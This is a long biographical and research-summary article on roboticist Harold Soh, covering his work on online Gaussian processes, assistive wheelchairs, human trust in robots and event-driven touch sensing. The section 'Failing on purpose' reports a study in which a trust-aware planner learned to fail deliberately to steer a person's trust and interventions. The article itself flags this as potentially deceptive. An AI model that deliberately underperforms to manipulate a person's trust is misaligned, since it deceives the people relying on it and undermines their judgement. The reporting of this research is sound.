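# Harold Soh: career and research on trustworthy robots

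## From computer science student to roboticist, 2000 to 2016

Harold Soh is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who works on robots that people can collaborate with and have good reason to trust. According to the NUS page *Harold SOH Soon Hong*, as of 2026 he is an associate professor, director of the university's Computing Horizons Office and associate director of its AI lab. He also runs a research group called Collaborative Learning and Adaptive Robots (CLeAR). His field is human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots perceive, communicate with and work with each other. The field's main conference has the same name.

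Soh came to robotics late. He studied computer science and economics at the University of California, Davis, from 2000 to 2004 on a Regents Scholarship, and then spent three months at an audit firm. In a podcast interview, Discovering Academia's *Harold Soh*, he remembers being "a terrible auditor". After that, he did a master's degree in software engineering at the University of Melbourne, where he says he discovered research. His papers from those years cover computing topics unrelated to robots. One describes a programming environment for grid computing, which pools the power of many computers. Another concerns genetic algorithms, which look for good solutions to a problem by recombining and mutating earlier attempts. He won a best presentation award for it at a 2006 conference on evolutionary computation.

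From February 2006 to July 2009, Soh worked at the Institute of High Performance Computing, part of Singapore's public research agency A*STAR. His main project was on dengue, a viral disease that mosquitoes spread. The team used the genomics of the virus to work out how an epidemic had moved through the city, and published the results in the *Journal of Virology* in 2009. Soh's curriculum vitae also lists publications from this work on the energy of clusters of water molecules, travel routes on Singapore's public transport, and the timing of school closures during influenza outbreaks. He told Discovering Academia that machine learning connected this period to his later research, though the questions were quite different.

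### A doctorate on learning from a stream of data

In 2009 Soh moved to Imperial College London on a Khazanah Global Scholarship for a doctorate in artificial intelligence and robotics under Yiannis Demiris of the Personal Robotics Lab. He knew very little about mechanics or electronics, and recalls making a mess of soldering his first circuit board. Some of his early work there drew on what he already knew, including a 2011 paper with Demiris that used evolutionary methods to find policies for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

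The thesis itself took up online learning, in which a model updates after each new observation instead of training once on a fixed dataset. Soh (2013), in *Online spatio-temporal learning and prediction for adaptive robotic systems*, starts from the observation that people keep improving with experience, and argues that robots with a similar ability could extend their own skills over time. Sources differ on the date of the degree. Soh's curriculum vitae has November 2013, and a library record of the thesis also has 2013, but the NUS page has 2014. (They disagree on the master's too: March 2006 in the curriculum vitae, 2005 on the NUS page.)

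The tool he chose was the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and he came back to it years later for his models of human trust. It rests on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that returns a number for how similar two inputs are, together with the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. To predict the output at a new point x\*, the method compares x\* with the inputs it has stored and computes a mean and a variance:

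μ\* = k(x\*)ᵀα

σ\*² = k(x\*, x\*) + k(x\*)ᵀ C k(x\*)

Here k(x\*) is the list of similarities between the new point and the stored ones, and α is a list of weights that depends on the outputs seen so far. The first term of the variance is the uncertainty the model would have with no data. The second term, which uses the matrix C, reduces that uncertainty when x\* is close to stored points. When x\* is far from all of them, the similarities shrink towards zero, so the prediction falls back to a default and the variance stays large. This is useful for a robot because the same calculation gives both a prediction and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.

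In the standard form, training time grows with the cube of the number of observations and memory with the square, so twice the data takes eight times as long to train on. This is a problem for a robot, which collects 36,000 readings in an hour if it reads its sensors ten times a second. Soh and Demiris therefore built on an existing approximation that keeps only a limited set of stored points. Each new reading gets a novelty score, γ = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k, where K holds the similarities among the stored points. The score measures how much of the new reading the stored points cannot account for. If it is below a small threshold, the algorithm adjusts α and C and discards the reading; otherwise, it adds the reading to the set. Once the set is full, the algorithm deletes the point with the lowest score. This limits the computation per step, however long the robot runs.

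Soh's own contribution was to give this model a memory. A single sensor reading is often ambiguous, and what came just before it can settle the matter. The kernel of the Spatio-Temporal Online Recursive Kernel Gaussian Process (STORK-GP) compares two moments by their current readings and also by their histories:

k_t(x, x′) = exp(−½ d²) · exp((k_{t−1}(x, x′) − 1) / σ_ρ²)

where d is a weighted distance between the current readings, k_{t−1} is the similarity of the two histories one step earlier, and σ_ρ sets how heavily the past counts. If the histories match, k_{t−1} equals 1 and the second factor drops out. If they have nothing in common, the factor falls to exp(−1/σ_ρ²), which comes to about 0.44 at the setting Soh later used on a wheelchair (σ_ρ = 1.1). Two moments with identical readings but unrelated pasts then count as less than half as similar as they would have otherwise.

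### Recognising objects by touch

The first application was identifying objects held in a robot hand. In *Online Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Experts with Application to Tactile Classification*, Soh, Su and Demiris (2012) combined an array of STORK-GPs into a classifier that could learn new objects as someone presented them, without retraining from scratch. The paper was a finalist for the best cognitive robotics paper at IROS, a large robotics conference.

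Soh passed the data on to other researchers, and *ST-HMP* (Madry, Bo and colleagues, 2014) describes it most fully. The hand belonged to an iCub, a humanoid research robot, and had twelve pressure sensors on each of its five fingers. It grasped nine everyday objects (three bottles, two soda cans, two soft toys, a lotion and a book) 20 times each, and closed on nothing another 20 times to form a tenth class. In each grasp, the hand closed slowly until it detected contact, then pressed faster until it could move no further. A typical grasp gave only about twelve readings, at ten per second.

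Soh's method identified 99.3% of grasps correctly. The comparison methods were offline, meaning they learned from the whole training set at once. A decision tree reached 98.5%. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the widest boundary between classes, reached 83.5% with all the input features and 99.5% after a genetic algorithm selected the best ones. Madry and colleagues then reached 100% with features learned from the raw sensor data.

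Four methods scored 98% or higher on this dataset, which has ten classes and one hand, so it is too easy to rank them. A learner that processed one observation at a time was almost as accurate as methods that saw all the data at once, which is the more informative result. Soh, Su and Demiris also gave people a similar task, with the right answer after each attempt, to see how humans learn under the same conditions.

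*Incrementally Learning Objects by Touch*, which Soh and Demiris published in 2014, also covers the usual practical case, in which no teacher labels the objects. The system then learns without supervision, using novelty scores and extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large deviations. It also produces a probability for each object while a grasp is still under way. The underlying model was related to STORK-GP, which Soh and Demiris had developed from reservoir computing in *Spatio-temporal learning with the online finite and infinite echo-state Gaussian processes* (2014). Reservoir computing uses a fixed recurrent network that holds a fading trace of recent inputs. Other researchers were still working on the same general problem in 2025. The method in *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (2025) also splits a data stream among several Gaussian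 processes, according to how similar and how recent the data are.

### A wheelchair that learns when to help

The second half of the thesis applied the same mathematics to a person's behaviour. Standard powered wheelchairs demand spatial and problem-solving skills that many young disabled children lack, and clinicians are reluctant to provide them for safety reasons. In *Towards Early Mobility Independence*, Soh and Demiris (2012) considered this a serious loss, since children develop by exploring. They built the Assistive Robotic Transport for Youngsters (ARTY) by adding laser scanners and a computer that steers away from collisions to a commercial children's wheelchair, the Ottobock Skippi. ARTY could drive itself or share control so that a child could practise. Eureka's *Children's robotic wheelchair selected for UK Dyson Award runners up* reported that it was one of eight UK runners-up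 for the 2012 James Dyson Award. The team tested the chair with users at a children's hospital, and Soh recalls getting the system working with two disabled children and how happy they were to try it.

Judging when to help a driver is harder than avoiding walls. An occupational therapist teaching a child to drive has to make this judgement, because too little help frustrates the child and too much makes the child dependent on it. Rules for when to help are hard to write, so in *When and How to Help* (2013), Soh and Demiris used learning by demonstration, in which a robot learns a behaviour from examples instead of programmed rules. The examples usually show the task itself, in this case driving, but Soh and Demiris recorded a helper assisting a driver and had the system learn the helper's part. They called this learning assistance by demonstration.

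The model uses one STORK-GP to estimate, at every moment, the probability that the helper would step in, and a second to predict what the helper would then do with the controls. The nineteen inputs are the chair's forward and turning speeds, the speeds the driver is asking for, and fifteen laser distances to whatever lies ahead. The first STORK-GP trains throughout a demonstration, since moments without help are also examples, while the second trains only when the helper is in control. Afterwards, the chair takes over whenever the estimated probability reaches 0.5 and applies the second STORK-GP's mean prediction.

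For the tests, Soh and Demiris imitated a disability by capping the speed of right turns, which made sharp ones very slow. They changed nothing else, so a good assistant would help at two corners of the course and not interfere elsewhere. Soh acted as the helper, taking over with a wireless joystick. The first tests used a simulated robot. Then twelve able-bodied adults aged 21 to 38 each drove the real ARTY around an office for four laps, with obstacle avoidance switched on.

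| Condition | Simulated driver, mean lap (s) | Twelve adults, mean lap (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control | 34.6 | 48.5 |
| Right turns capped | 59.1 | 76.7 |
| Capped, human helper | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| Capped, model after one demonstration | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| Capped, model after three demonstrations | 40.4 | not tested |

In simulation, the model learned the timing of help from one demonstration, reaching an AUC of about 0.95. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random moment when the helper stepped in than to a random moment when he did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The estimated probability of help also began to rise well before the helper took over.

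The human trial is weaker evidence than the reported speedup suggests. Soh and Demiris gave a "speedup of 137%", which means that people drove 1.37 times as fast with the model as without it, and their lap times fell by about 27%. Everyone also drove the laps in the same order. The model had to train on the third lap before it could help, so it always came last, when the drivers had had the most practice. Soh and Demiris acknowledged this possible bias, and the table gives some reason to take it seriously. People were faster on their third lap, with capped turns and a human helper, than on their first, with full control. Practice could explain part of that, and so could a helper who knew the course well.

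Practice is a weaker explanation for where the model helped. It assisted at the two sharp corners but not on the gentle right turns on the way back, much as Soh had done. In the eleven complete surveys, 63% of drivers liked having the assistance, whether it came from the human or the model. All of them agreed that the human had made them faster, compared with 73% for the model, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial leaves open whether these results carry over to disabled children, whose difficulties are more complicated than a cap on right turns and change as they learn. As future work, Soh and Demiris listed tests with the intended users and adaptation to drivers who improve.

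A journal version followed in 2015, in which paired haptic controllers replaced the simple joystick takeover. A haptic controller is a hand control with motors that push back, so when two are linked, the driver and helper can feel each other's movements. Demiris's lab continued this work after Soh left. In *One-shot Assistance Estimation from Expert Demonstrations for a Shared Control Wheelchair System*, Kucukyilmaz and Demiris also had a human assist through haptic shared control and trained a Gaussian process on that assistance, but the user drove freely instead of around a set course. They too found that a single demonstration was enough for the model to estimate the helper's actions. A later doctoral thesis under Demiris, *Learning to assist in triadic human-robot interaction* (2020), added software that simulates several kinds of disability, so the method can be tested on more than one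 impairment.

### Two postdoctoral posts, 2013 to 2016

Soh then stopped working on robots for three years. In October 2013 he returned to Singapore on a fellowship from the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology and joined a programme there on future urban mobility. He contributed to SimMobility, a simulator of city traffic at the level of individual vehicles and travellers, and to a simulation study of the supply of and demand for self-driving cars on call.

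In October 2015 he moved to the University of Toronto, where he split his time between a cognitive engineering laboratory and a group working on data-driven decision making. He worked there on software that adapts to its user. With Scott Sanner, Greg Jamieson and others, he applied deep learning to the sequence of a person's actions to recommend what an interface should offer next. Some of the same group also built an adaptive interface for analysts who monitor computer networks for attacks. Soh continued to work on recommender systems after Toronto. *Generation Meets Recommendation*, written with Thanh Vinh Vo, proposes new items designed to appeal to groups of users instead of choosing from an existing catalogue. It was runner-up for best long paper at the 2018 ACM conference on recommender systems.

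## Joining NUS and modelling human trust in robots, 2017 to 2020

In February 2017 Soh joined NUS as an assistant professor of computer science and began building the CLeAR group. According to his curriculum vitae, two doctoral students, Yaqi Xie and Abdul Fatir Ansari, and a postdoctoral researcher, Young Lee, started with him that year. Trust in robots had fascinated him since his doctorate, according to NUS Computing's *Humans, Robots, and the Trust that binds them* (2020). He began studying it with David Hsu, a professor in the same department, and Min Chen, also at NUS. They combined mathematical models with experiments on people. In 2018 papers from this work were best-paper finalists at two conferences, HRI and Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS).

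Soh distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. He told Discovering Academia that trustworthiness is a property of the robot, such as a guarantee about its performance or safety, while trust is on the human side. People may distrust a robot that is fully capable of a task, or trust one that isn't. Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to the robot's trustworthiness.

Soh's definition of trust varies. In *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks*, Soh, Shu and colleagues (2018) treat it as a belief that the robot is competent and reliable enough to complete a task. In the interview, he called it our willingness to put ourselves at risk from what the robot does. A person can have the belief without the willingness. For example, someone may think that a robot will probably carry a wine glass safely but still not let it try, because avoiding a broken glass matters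 more to them than the help. Researchers can ask about the belief in a questionnaire, but the willingness shows mainly in what people do.

### Planning around a person's trust

Chen was first author of the HRI paper, *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, written with Stefanos Nikolaidis (University of Southern California), Soh, Hsu and Siddhartha Srinivasa (University of Washington). *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) extends this work to robots that sometimes fail. In one of the team's studies, a robot arm was able to clear a table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break. The robot could have earned their trust first by moving something less fragile.

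To make a robot plan this way, they used a POMDP, the framework for acting under hidden information that Soh had worked with in 2011. The robot can see which objects are still on the table, but it can't see the person's trust, which the model represents as a level from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each level and updates it as the person reacts. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole task, counting their effect on trust as well as their immediate result.

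The table held three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team earned points as follows:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The planner needs a model of how trust changes and how it affects what people do. Chen and colleagues fit this model to data from 222 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and answered a four-question trust survey after every step. In the model, the next trust level is a linear function of the current one plus random noise, with a separate function for each outcome, such as a success with a bottle. Trust rose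 after successes and fell after failures, and it fell more when it had been high.

For the person's choice, the model first turns trust into b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with that object. The probability of letting the robot continue is then

P = S(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and the two r values are the points in the table. Someone who gives the robot an even chance (b = 0.5) would let it take a bottle about 62% of the time but the glass only 5% of the time. If b rises to 0.9, the figure for the glass becomes 86%. So a robot can start with bottles even when trust is low, and the trust it gains there matters most for the glass.

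Including trust made the model fit people's choices only slightly better than a version without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), and the version with trust has more coefficients to adjust. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence when they compared the planner with a robot that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first, in tests with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real arm. The planner moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. Teams working with the planner scored significantly more points in both experiments. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

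The robot always succeeded in these tests, so every intervention lost the team points. Average trust also developed in much the same way in both groups, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to early successes having a larger effect than later ones. The planner's gain came from reaching for the glass once trust had built up. No group had a robot that followed a fixed order from safe to fragile without estimating trust, so the experiments can't show how much of the gain came from the estimate and how much from the order.

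### Failing on purpose

More trust is harmful if the robot is likely to break the glass. Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of failing with the glass, cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3, and allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object. The planner found a strategy that nobody had programmed. The robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot can go for the glass expecting them to step in again. If the person lets it take the can, trust is probably high, so the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to make the person more likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

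In 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The difference is statistically significant and supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that a robot should not simply maximise trust, but the result depends entirely on their learned model of human behaviour. They tested the strategy only in simulation, although NUS Computing describes it as part of an experiment with participants.

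Soh told NUS Computing that intentional failures "can have costs and be viewed as deceptive", and that they need careful thought before they are used. They could also undermine the model, which assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who knew that the robot sometimes failed on purpose would learn little from a dropped bottle about whether it could handle the glass. A warning would be simpler and more honest, but this robot arm couldn't speak.

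### How trust carries over between tasks

The table-clearing model has one trust level for the whole robot, so a success with a bottle automatically raises trust in the robot's handling of the glass. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. The RSS paper, which Soh wrote with Pan Shu, Chen and Hsu, tests how far trust carries over from one task to another, an effect they call trust transfer. An extended version, with Xie as a co-author, appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2020.

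Soh and colleagues recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24, on a university campus. They ran the same experiment in a household setting and a driving setting. In the household setting, a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, worked in a lab that looked like a studio apartment. Six of its tasks involved picking up and placing objects, such as a soda bottle or a lemon, and six involved moving around the room. In the driving setting, participants wore a virtual reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car that had six parking tasks and six road tasks, such as merging lanes.

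Participants first sorted the twelve tasks by category and difficulty, so the study used each person's own judgement of which tasks were similar. They rated their trust in the robot on three tasks, using a seven-point scale. Then they watched it try two other tasks of the same category and difficulty and either succeed at both or fail at both, and rated the three tasks again. The failures were mild, such as missing an object or stopping too far ahead of a parking space, because a severe failure might have destroyed trust altogether.

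The first of four hypotheses was that people trust a robot to a similar degree on tasks of the same category. This held clearly. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in a task of the same category differed from their trust in the task they had watched by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other category. The second hypothesis was that a demonstration changes trust more for similar tasks. This also held in both settings, though trust in the other category changed too.

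The third hypothesis was that trust after a success transfers more easily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving setting, the gap between the observed task and the new one was 1.25 points when the new task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder. The paper's household averages, 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, contradict its text and figure, so they are probably transposed. The fourth hypothesis was that distrust after a failure transfers more easily to harder tasks. The results were in that direction but weren't statistically significant. These two comparisons are the weakest part of the study because each uses only about half of an already small group.

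Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the robot to do tasks like the ones they had seen, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different category. A single trust level may therefore be adequate for a robot that only clears tables, where every task is picking something up, but it is a poor guide once the same robot does different kinds of work.

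People with more experience of robots initially trusted them more, although this result passes only a lenient threshold for significance. The paper's table links video-game experience to how much trust changed, and Soh and colleagues suggest that any link with initial trust may be negative. The paper therefore doesn't support NUS Computing's statement that playing video games also raised initial trust.

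### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues replaced the single trust level with a function, τ(x), that takes a description of a task x and returns a trust level between 0 and 1. When a person sees the robot succeed or fail at one task, the whole function changes. The team built three versions of the function.

The Bayesian version treats the person as a rational learner who has a hidden function f(x) for how capable the robot seems at each task. After an outcome c, which is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the person's beliefs about f change by Bayes' rule:

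p_new(f) ∝ P(c | f, x) · p_old(f)

Versions of f that made the outcome likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The starting beliefs are a Gaussian process, and the exact result of the update isn't one, so the method replaces it with the closest Gaussian process. This leads to the same weights α and matrix C as in Soh's doctoral work. In the simplest case, where f starts with an average of zero, trust is

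τ(x) = Φ(μ(x) / σ(x))

where μ(x) is the current average of f for that task and σ(x) combines the uncertainty about f with noise in the outcomes. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. With no evidence, μ(x) is zero and trust is 0.5.

The more similar two tasks are, the more an observation of one changes the model's estimate for the other. The kernel calculates similarity as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the tasks on a learned map that Soh and colleagues call a psychological task space. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.78, so after a first success μ rises 78% as much for the other task as for the one the person watched. At a distance of 2, it rises only 2% as much. To place a task on the map, the model averages the word vectors (lists of 50 numbers that represent the meanings of words) for the task's description, then reduces the average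 to three numbers. Although the model had no information about categories or difficulty, it placed tasks of the same category close together.

This kernel is symmetric, meaning the similarity between a hard task and an easy one is the same in both directions. On its own, it can't explain why trust transfers more readily to easier tasks. The best solution was to start the model with an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, which represent the average person's earlier experience. The model learned their positions on the map from the data. New evidence has to outweigh the imaginary failure before trust rises on tasks close to it.

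But people may not follow Bayes' rule, so the neural version learns the update from data. A recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, compresses what the person has seen into a list of numbers, θ. It learns how much of the old θ to keep after each outcome. A second network turns the task into another list, z. Trust is then S(θᵀz), where S is the same S-shaped function as in the table-clearing model. The hybrid version keeps the Bayesian update, including the imaginary experiences, and adds a correction to α from a small neural network.

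To test the models, Soh and colleagues left either some participants or one task out of the training data, then predicted the missing trust scores. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. The linear baseline updates a single trust level based on the robot's successes and failures, regardless of the task.

| Model | Household, new people | Driving, new people | Household, new task | Driving, new task |
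|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Bayesian, with imaginary experiences | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Linear baseline | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid has the lowest error in every column, but the size of its advantage varies. For new people in the household setting, the linear baseline achieves about three-quarters of the hybrid's improvement over constant trust, so most of the benefit there comes from knowing whether the robot succeeded. For a driving task missing from the training data, which is the case the models were meant for, the baseline achieves only about half. The neural correction was sometimes large when the Bayesian change was close to zero, which Soh and colleagues take as a sign that trust isn't purely Bayesian. But removing the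 Bayesian part made predictions worse, possibly because there was so little data.

The word vectors let the model predict trust for tasks that nobody in the study had rated. After a robot avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana". It also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". That phrase resembles other navigation tasks, and the word vectors don't represent what is physically possible. Soh and colleagues suggest fixing this with better task descriptions, which would leave the rest of the method unchanged.

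They also acknowledge the experiment's limits. Each participant watched only two tasks, nothing important was at stake, and the trust scores were self-reported. Participants didn't work with the robot either, so the study doesn't show whether a robot using these models would be a better partner.

### Capability and intention

People can believe that a robot is capable of a task and still doubt its intentions. A passenger may be confident that a self-driving car can handle traffic but suspect that it will compromise safety to arrive sooner. Xie, Bodala, Desmond Ong, Hsu and Soh (2019) studied beliefs about both capability and intention in an online game with 400 people, and presented the work at HRI as *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*.

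Players decided whether to let a drone choose its own destination or to spend points to take control. The drone had high or low capability, and it either sought or avoided risk. In a thunderstorm, for example, a capable drone succeeded 66% of the time and a poor one never did. Players saw the results of five search missions, then made decisions about mapping and firefighting missions without seeing any results. Mapping needed the same skill as searching, taking photos in bad weather, but involved no difference in risk. Firefighting needed a new skill but again involved a choice between safe and risky targets.

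Beliefs about capability carried over better from searching to mapping than to firefighting, while the reverse was true for beliefs about risk-taking. One sentence in the paper states the second result backwards, but the numbers are clear. The differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, capability ratings changed by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Risk-taking ratings changed by 0.22 and 0.16, respectively.

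Players who preferred the risky option were more likely to hand over control if they thought the drone liked risk too, while cautious players were less likely to. A statistical model predicted these decisions better when it included capability, intention and the player's own preference as well as overall trust. Soh summarised the findings for NUS Computing by saying that people check whether the robot can achieve its goal and whether its intentions are similar to theirs.

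Half of the players thought another person was controlling the drone, although the same software controlled it for everyone. They reported more trust than the players who knew they had a robot, but they didn't hand over control significantly more often. Reported trust may therefore not predict behaviour well, and the trust transfer study relied on it alone. The game did measure behaviour, but it lasted half an hour and players could lose only points and the chance of a $10 bonus, so people may decide differently when a robot could hurt them.

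In 2020 Soh published a review of the field with Bing Cai Kok, a research assistant in his lab. According to CLeAR, it examines how advances in psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement), trustworthy systems and deep learning could help with trust in real-world interactions. Kok and Soh define trust as a hidden variable with several dimensions that links a person's experience to whether they rely on the robot when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Their definition covers both belief and the willingness to take a risk.

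They give examples of too little trust and too much. In 1994, an air traffic controller who distrusted a wind-shear alarm passed on only one of its three warnings before a plane crash in North Carolina that killed 37 people. In a simulated fire, people ignored an exit sign and followed a robot the wrong way, even though the robot had already performed badly.

Kok and Soh found many ways to influence trust, from apologies after a mistake to planners like the one for clearing tables, but much less work connecting trust to proof that a robot deserves it. They suggest formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties, as a possible link, but current tools struggle with anything as complicated as a person and a robot working together. They also question the structure of trust models, since researchers usually assume causal relationships between factors without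 testing them.

Kok and Soh's most basic concern is how trust is measured. Few trust questionnaires had gone through confirmatory testing, and they found only one mention of whether such a scale measures the same thing in different groups or at different times. Without evidence that it does, a change in scores may not mean a change in trust. This concern also applies to Soh's own trust transfer study, which compares people's answers before and after a demonstration.

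## The CLeAR lab's work on touch, communication and generative models, 2018 to 2026

The trust models are one part of the CLeAR Lab's work. The lab's *About CLeAR* divides that work into three areas: physical skills for robots, mainly touch and control; social skills, which cover trust and communication; and machine learning, with an emphasis on robot learning and on generative models, which learn patterns in their training data and use them to produce new examples.

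### An electronic skin that signals changes

Soh had worked on touch during his doctorate, with a robot hand that took about ten readings a second. In 2018 he returned to the subject with Benjamin Tee, who works on electronic skin in the NUS materials science department. Tasbolat Taunyazov started a doctorate in the lab the same year under Soh and Yan Wu of A\*STAR, and became first author of the lab's best-known papers on touch.

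Many robot skins read their sensing points, called taxels, one after another. Adding taxels gives finer detail but slows each round of readings and requires more wiring. Tee and Soh's groups used a skin in which a taxel sends an electrical pulse only when the pressure on it changes. Each taxel has its own pulse pattern, and a decoder can separate the patterns even when they overlap, so all the taxels can share one wire. *Event-Driven Visual-Tactile Sensing and Learning for Robots* (Taunyazov, Sng and colleagues, 2020) describes NeuTouch, a robot fingertip that uses this skin and is about the size of a human fingertip. It has 39 taxels, and the design can have up to 240 without the readout delay exceeding a millisecond.

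They paired the fingertip with an event camera, whose pixels also signal only changes, and sent both streams to a spiking neural network. The units in such a network exchange pulses instead of continuous numbers. Each incoming pulse raises or lowers a unit's internal level for a short time, and the unit fires when the level crosses a threshold. The network has one output unit for each possible answer, and the unit that fires most often wins. To get answers sooner, Taunyazov and colleagues trained it to minimise

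L = ½ Σₙ (Σₜ ω(t) sₙ(t) − Σₜ ω(t) ŝₙ(t))²

where sₙ(t) records whether output unit n fires at time t, ŝₙ(t) is the target, and ω(t) is a weight that falls over time. Early pulses therefore count for more than late ones.

In the first experiment, a robot arm lifted a coffee can, a soft-drink bottle, a soy milk carton and a tuna can, each at five levels of fullness. The network had to identify both the container and the level, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time. It reached 71% with touch, 73% with vision and 81% with both. Vision beat the roughly 20% that Taunyazov and colleagues had expected because the bottle was partly see-through and the images also showed how far the softer containers gave way in the grip. They had assumed the images wouldn't show how full the containers were. A conventional network reached 80% with both senses, which is effectively a tie because the dataset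 had only 300 grasps.

The second experiment tested whether the robot could detect an object rotating in its grip. Two objects made of toy bricks had the same appearance and weight, but one had its hidden weights on one side. Vision alone classified every lift correctly from 0.15 seconds of data, while touch reached 91% at best. But touch was more accurate in the first few hundredths of a second, which matters if the robot is to tighten its grip in time.

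The clearest advantage was lower power use. The slip detector used 32 milliwatts on Loihi, an Intel chip for spiking networks, compared with 62 watts on a desktop graphics card at about the same speed. The paper's figure of 1,900 times less power comes from this comparison, which favours the chip because the graphics card is suited to much larger networks and spent part of each run waiting for data. Even a much smaller saving would help a battery-powered robot.

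### Feeling through a rod and a fork

People can feel things through a tool, such as a stick or fork. In *Extended Tactile Perception*, Taunyazov, Song and colleagues (2021) gave a robot a similar ability without putting any sensors in the tool. When something touches the far end of a rigid object, vibrations travel along it to the fingers. Physics can describe this for a plain rod, but the equations are hard to solve and require exact knowledge of the material, and a fork's shape complicates them further. The team instead trained machine-learning models on examples to link vibrations to contacts. They also modified the skin to take up to 4,000 readings a second instead of 1,000, and gave it 40 taxels and a softer surface. They called this version NUSkin.

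For the first task, a person tapped acrylic rods held by the robot, 1,000 times per rod, while a motion-capture system recorded where each tap landed. The best model was off by an average of 0.9 cm for a 20 cm rod, 1.2 cm for a 30 cm rod and 2.7 cm for a 50 cm rod. (These figures are from the paper's table, but its text gives 1.7 and 3.1 cm for the two longer rods.) If the taps were spread evenly, always guessing the middle of the 20 cm rod would give an average error of 5 cm. A BioTac, a commercial fingertip with a single vibration sensor, had an average error of 1.7 cm on the same rod.

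In the second task, the robot lowered an ordinary dinner fork into tofu, watermelon, banana, apple, green pepper or water, or onto an empty plate. It told the seven apart with close to 90% accuracy using NUSkin and 75% using the BioTac. Most mistakes were understandable, such as confusing apple with pepper or water with the empty plate. The arm used the same fork at the same angle and speed every time, so the result may not hold for a robot that moves more freely while feeding someone.

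It was harder to tell whether a person had a firm hold on an object the robot was handing over. The better models were mostly between 60% and 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Taunyazov and colleagues expected this, because a firm grip mainly involves steady force and this skin responds to changes in force.

They also tested how often a skin needs to take readings. Errors fell steeply as the rate rose to 1,000 readings a second and only slightly beyond that, and 2,000 was enough for these tasks. Using all 80 taxels on the two fingers worked better than using any one of them. The paper won the best paper award at IROS 2021. Taunyazov's thesis won the NUS School of Computing's prize for the best computer science doctorate in 2025, according to CLeAR Lab's *News*.

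Soh also co-founded TacnIQ, a touch technology startup, according to his speaker biography for a KTH summer school. Its first product was closely related to the lab's research. TacnIQ's *Hello, meet the new Tac-01* advertised a pair of 40-taxel sensors for robot grippers, with software to detect slipping and limit grip force so that a robot could pick up tofu without crushing it. The company expected to ship the sensors in early 2022.

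By 2025 the company was promoting a quite different product, Backy, which its chief executive, Aashish Mehta, discussed in an interview, *Singapore has been a great launchpad, owing to its structured safety frameworks* (Kothari, 2025). Workers wear the device on the lower back. Its motion and pressure sensors track their posture, and it nudges them softly when they lift or twist in a risky way. Mehta said that Backy was reducing posture-related strain and injury risk by more than 65% at partners such as the logistics company DHL, but he didn't explain how the company measured the reduction.

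The lab's own touch research has since moved towards language. The lab describes Octopi (2024) as combining readings from an optical touch sensor with a large vision-language model to reason about the physical properties of everyday objects. VLA-Touch (2025) adds touch to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

### Deciding what to tell someone

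A robot that helps a person often has far more information than the person can use. According to AI Singapore's *Creating robots that are clever communicators*, Soh was thinking about this when he recalled a series of experiments with toddlers in Germany. In one, an adult carrying a stack of books kept bumping into a closed cupboard, and the toddlers opened it. A robot needs a model of the other person to help in this way. Soh told AI Singapore that researchers can write such models by hand, which works for narrow tasks, or learn them from data, which is hard to collect.

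In *MIRROR*, Chen, Fong and Soh (2022) combine the two by starting from the robot's existing model of itself, so that the robot only has to learn how the person differs from it. (The first author is Kaiqi Chen, a doctoral student in the lab, not the Min Chen of the table-clearing studies.) The idea comes from social projection, the psychological theory that people tend to expect others to be like themselves.

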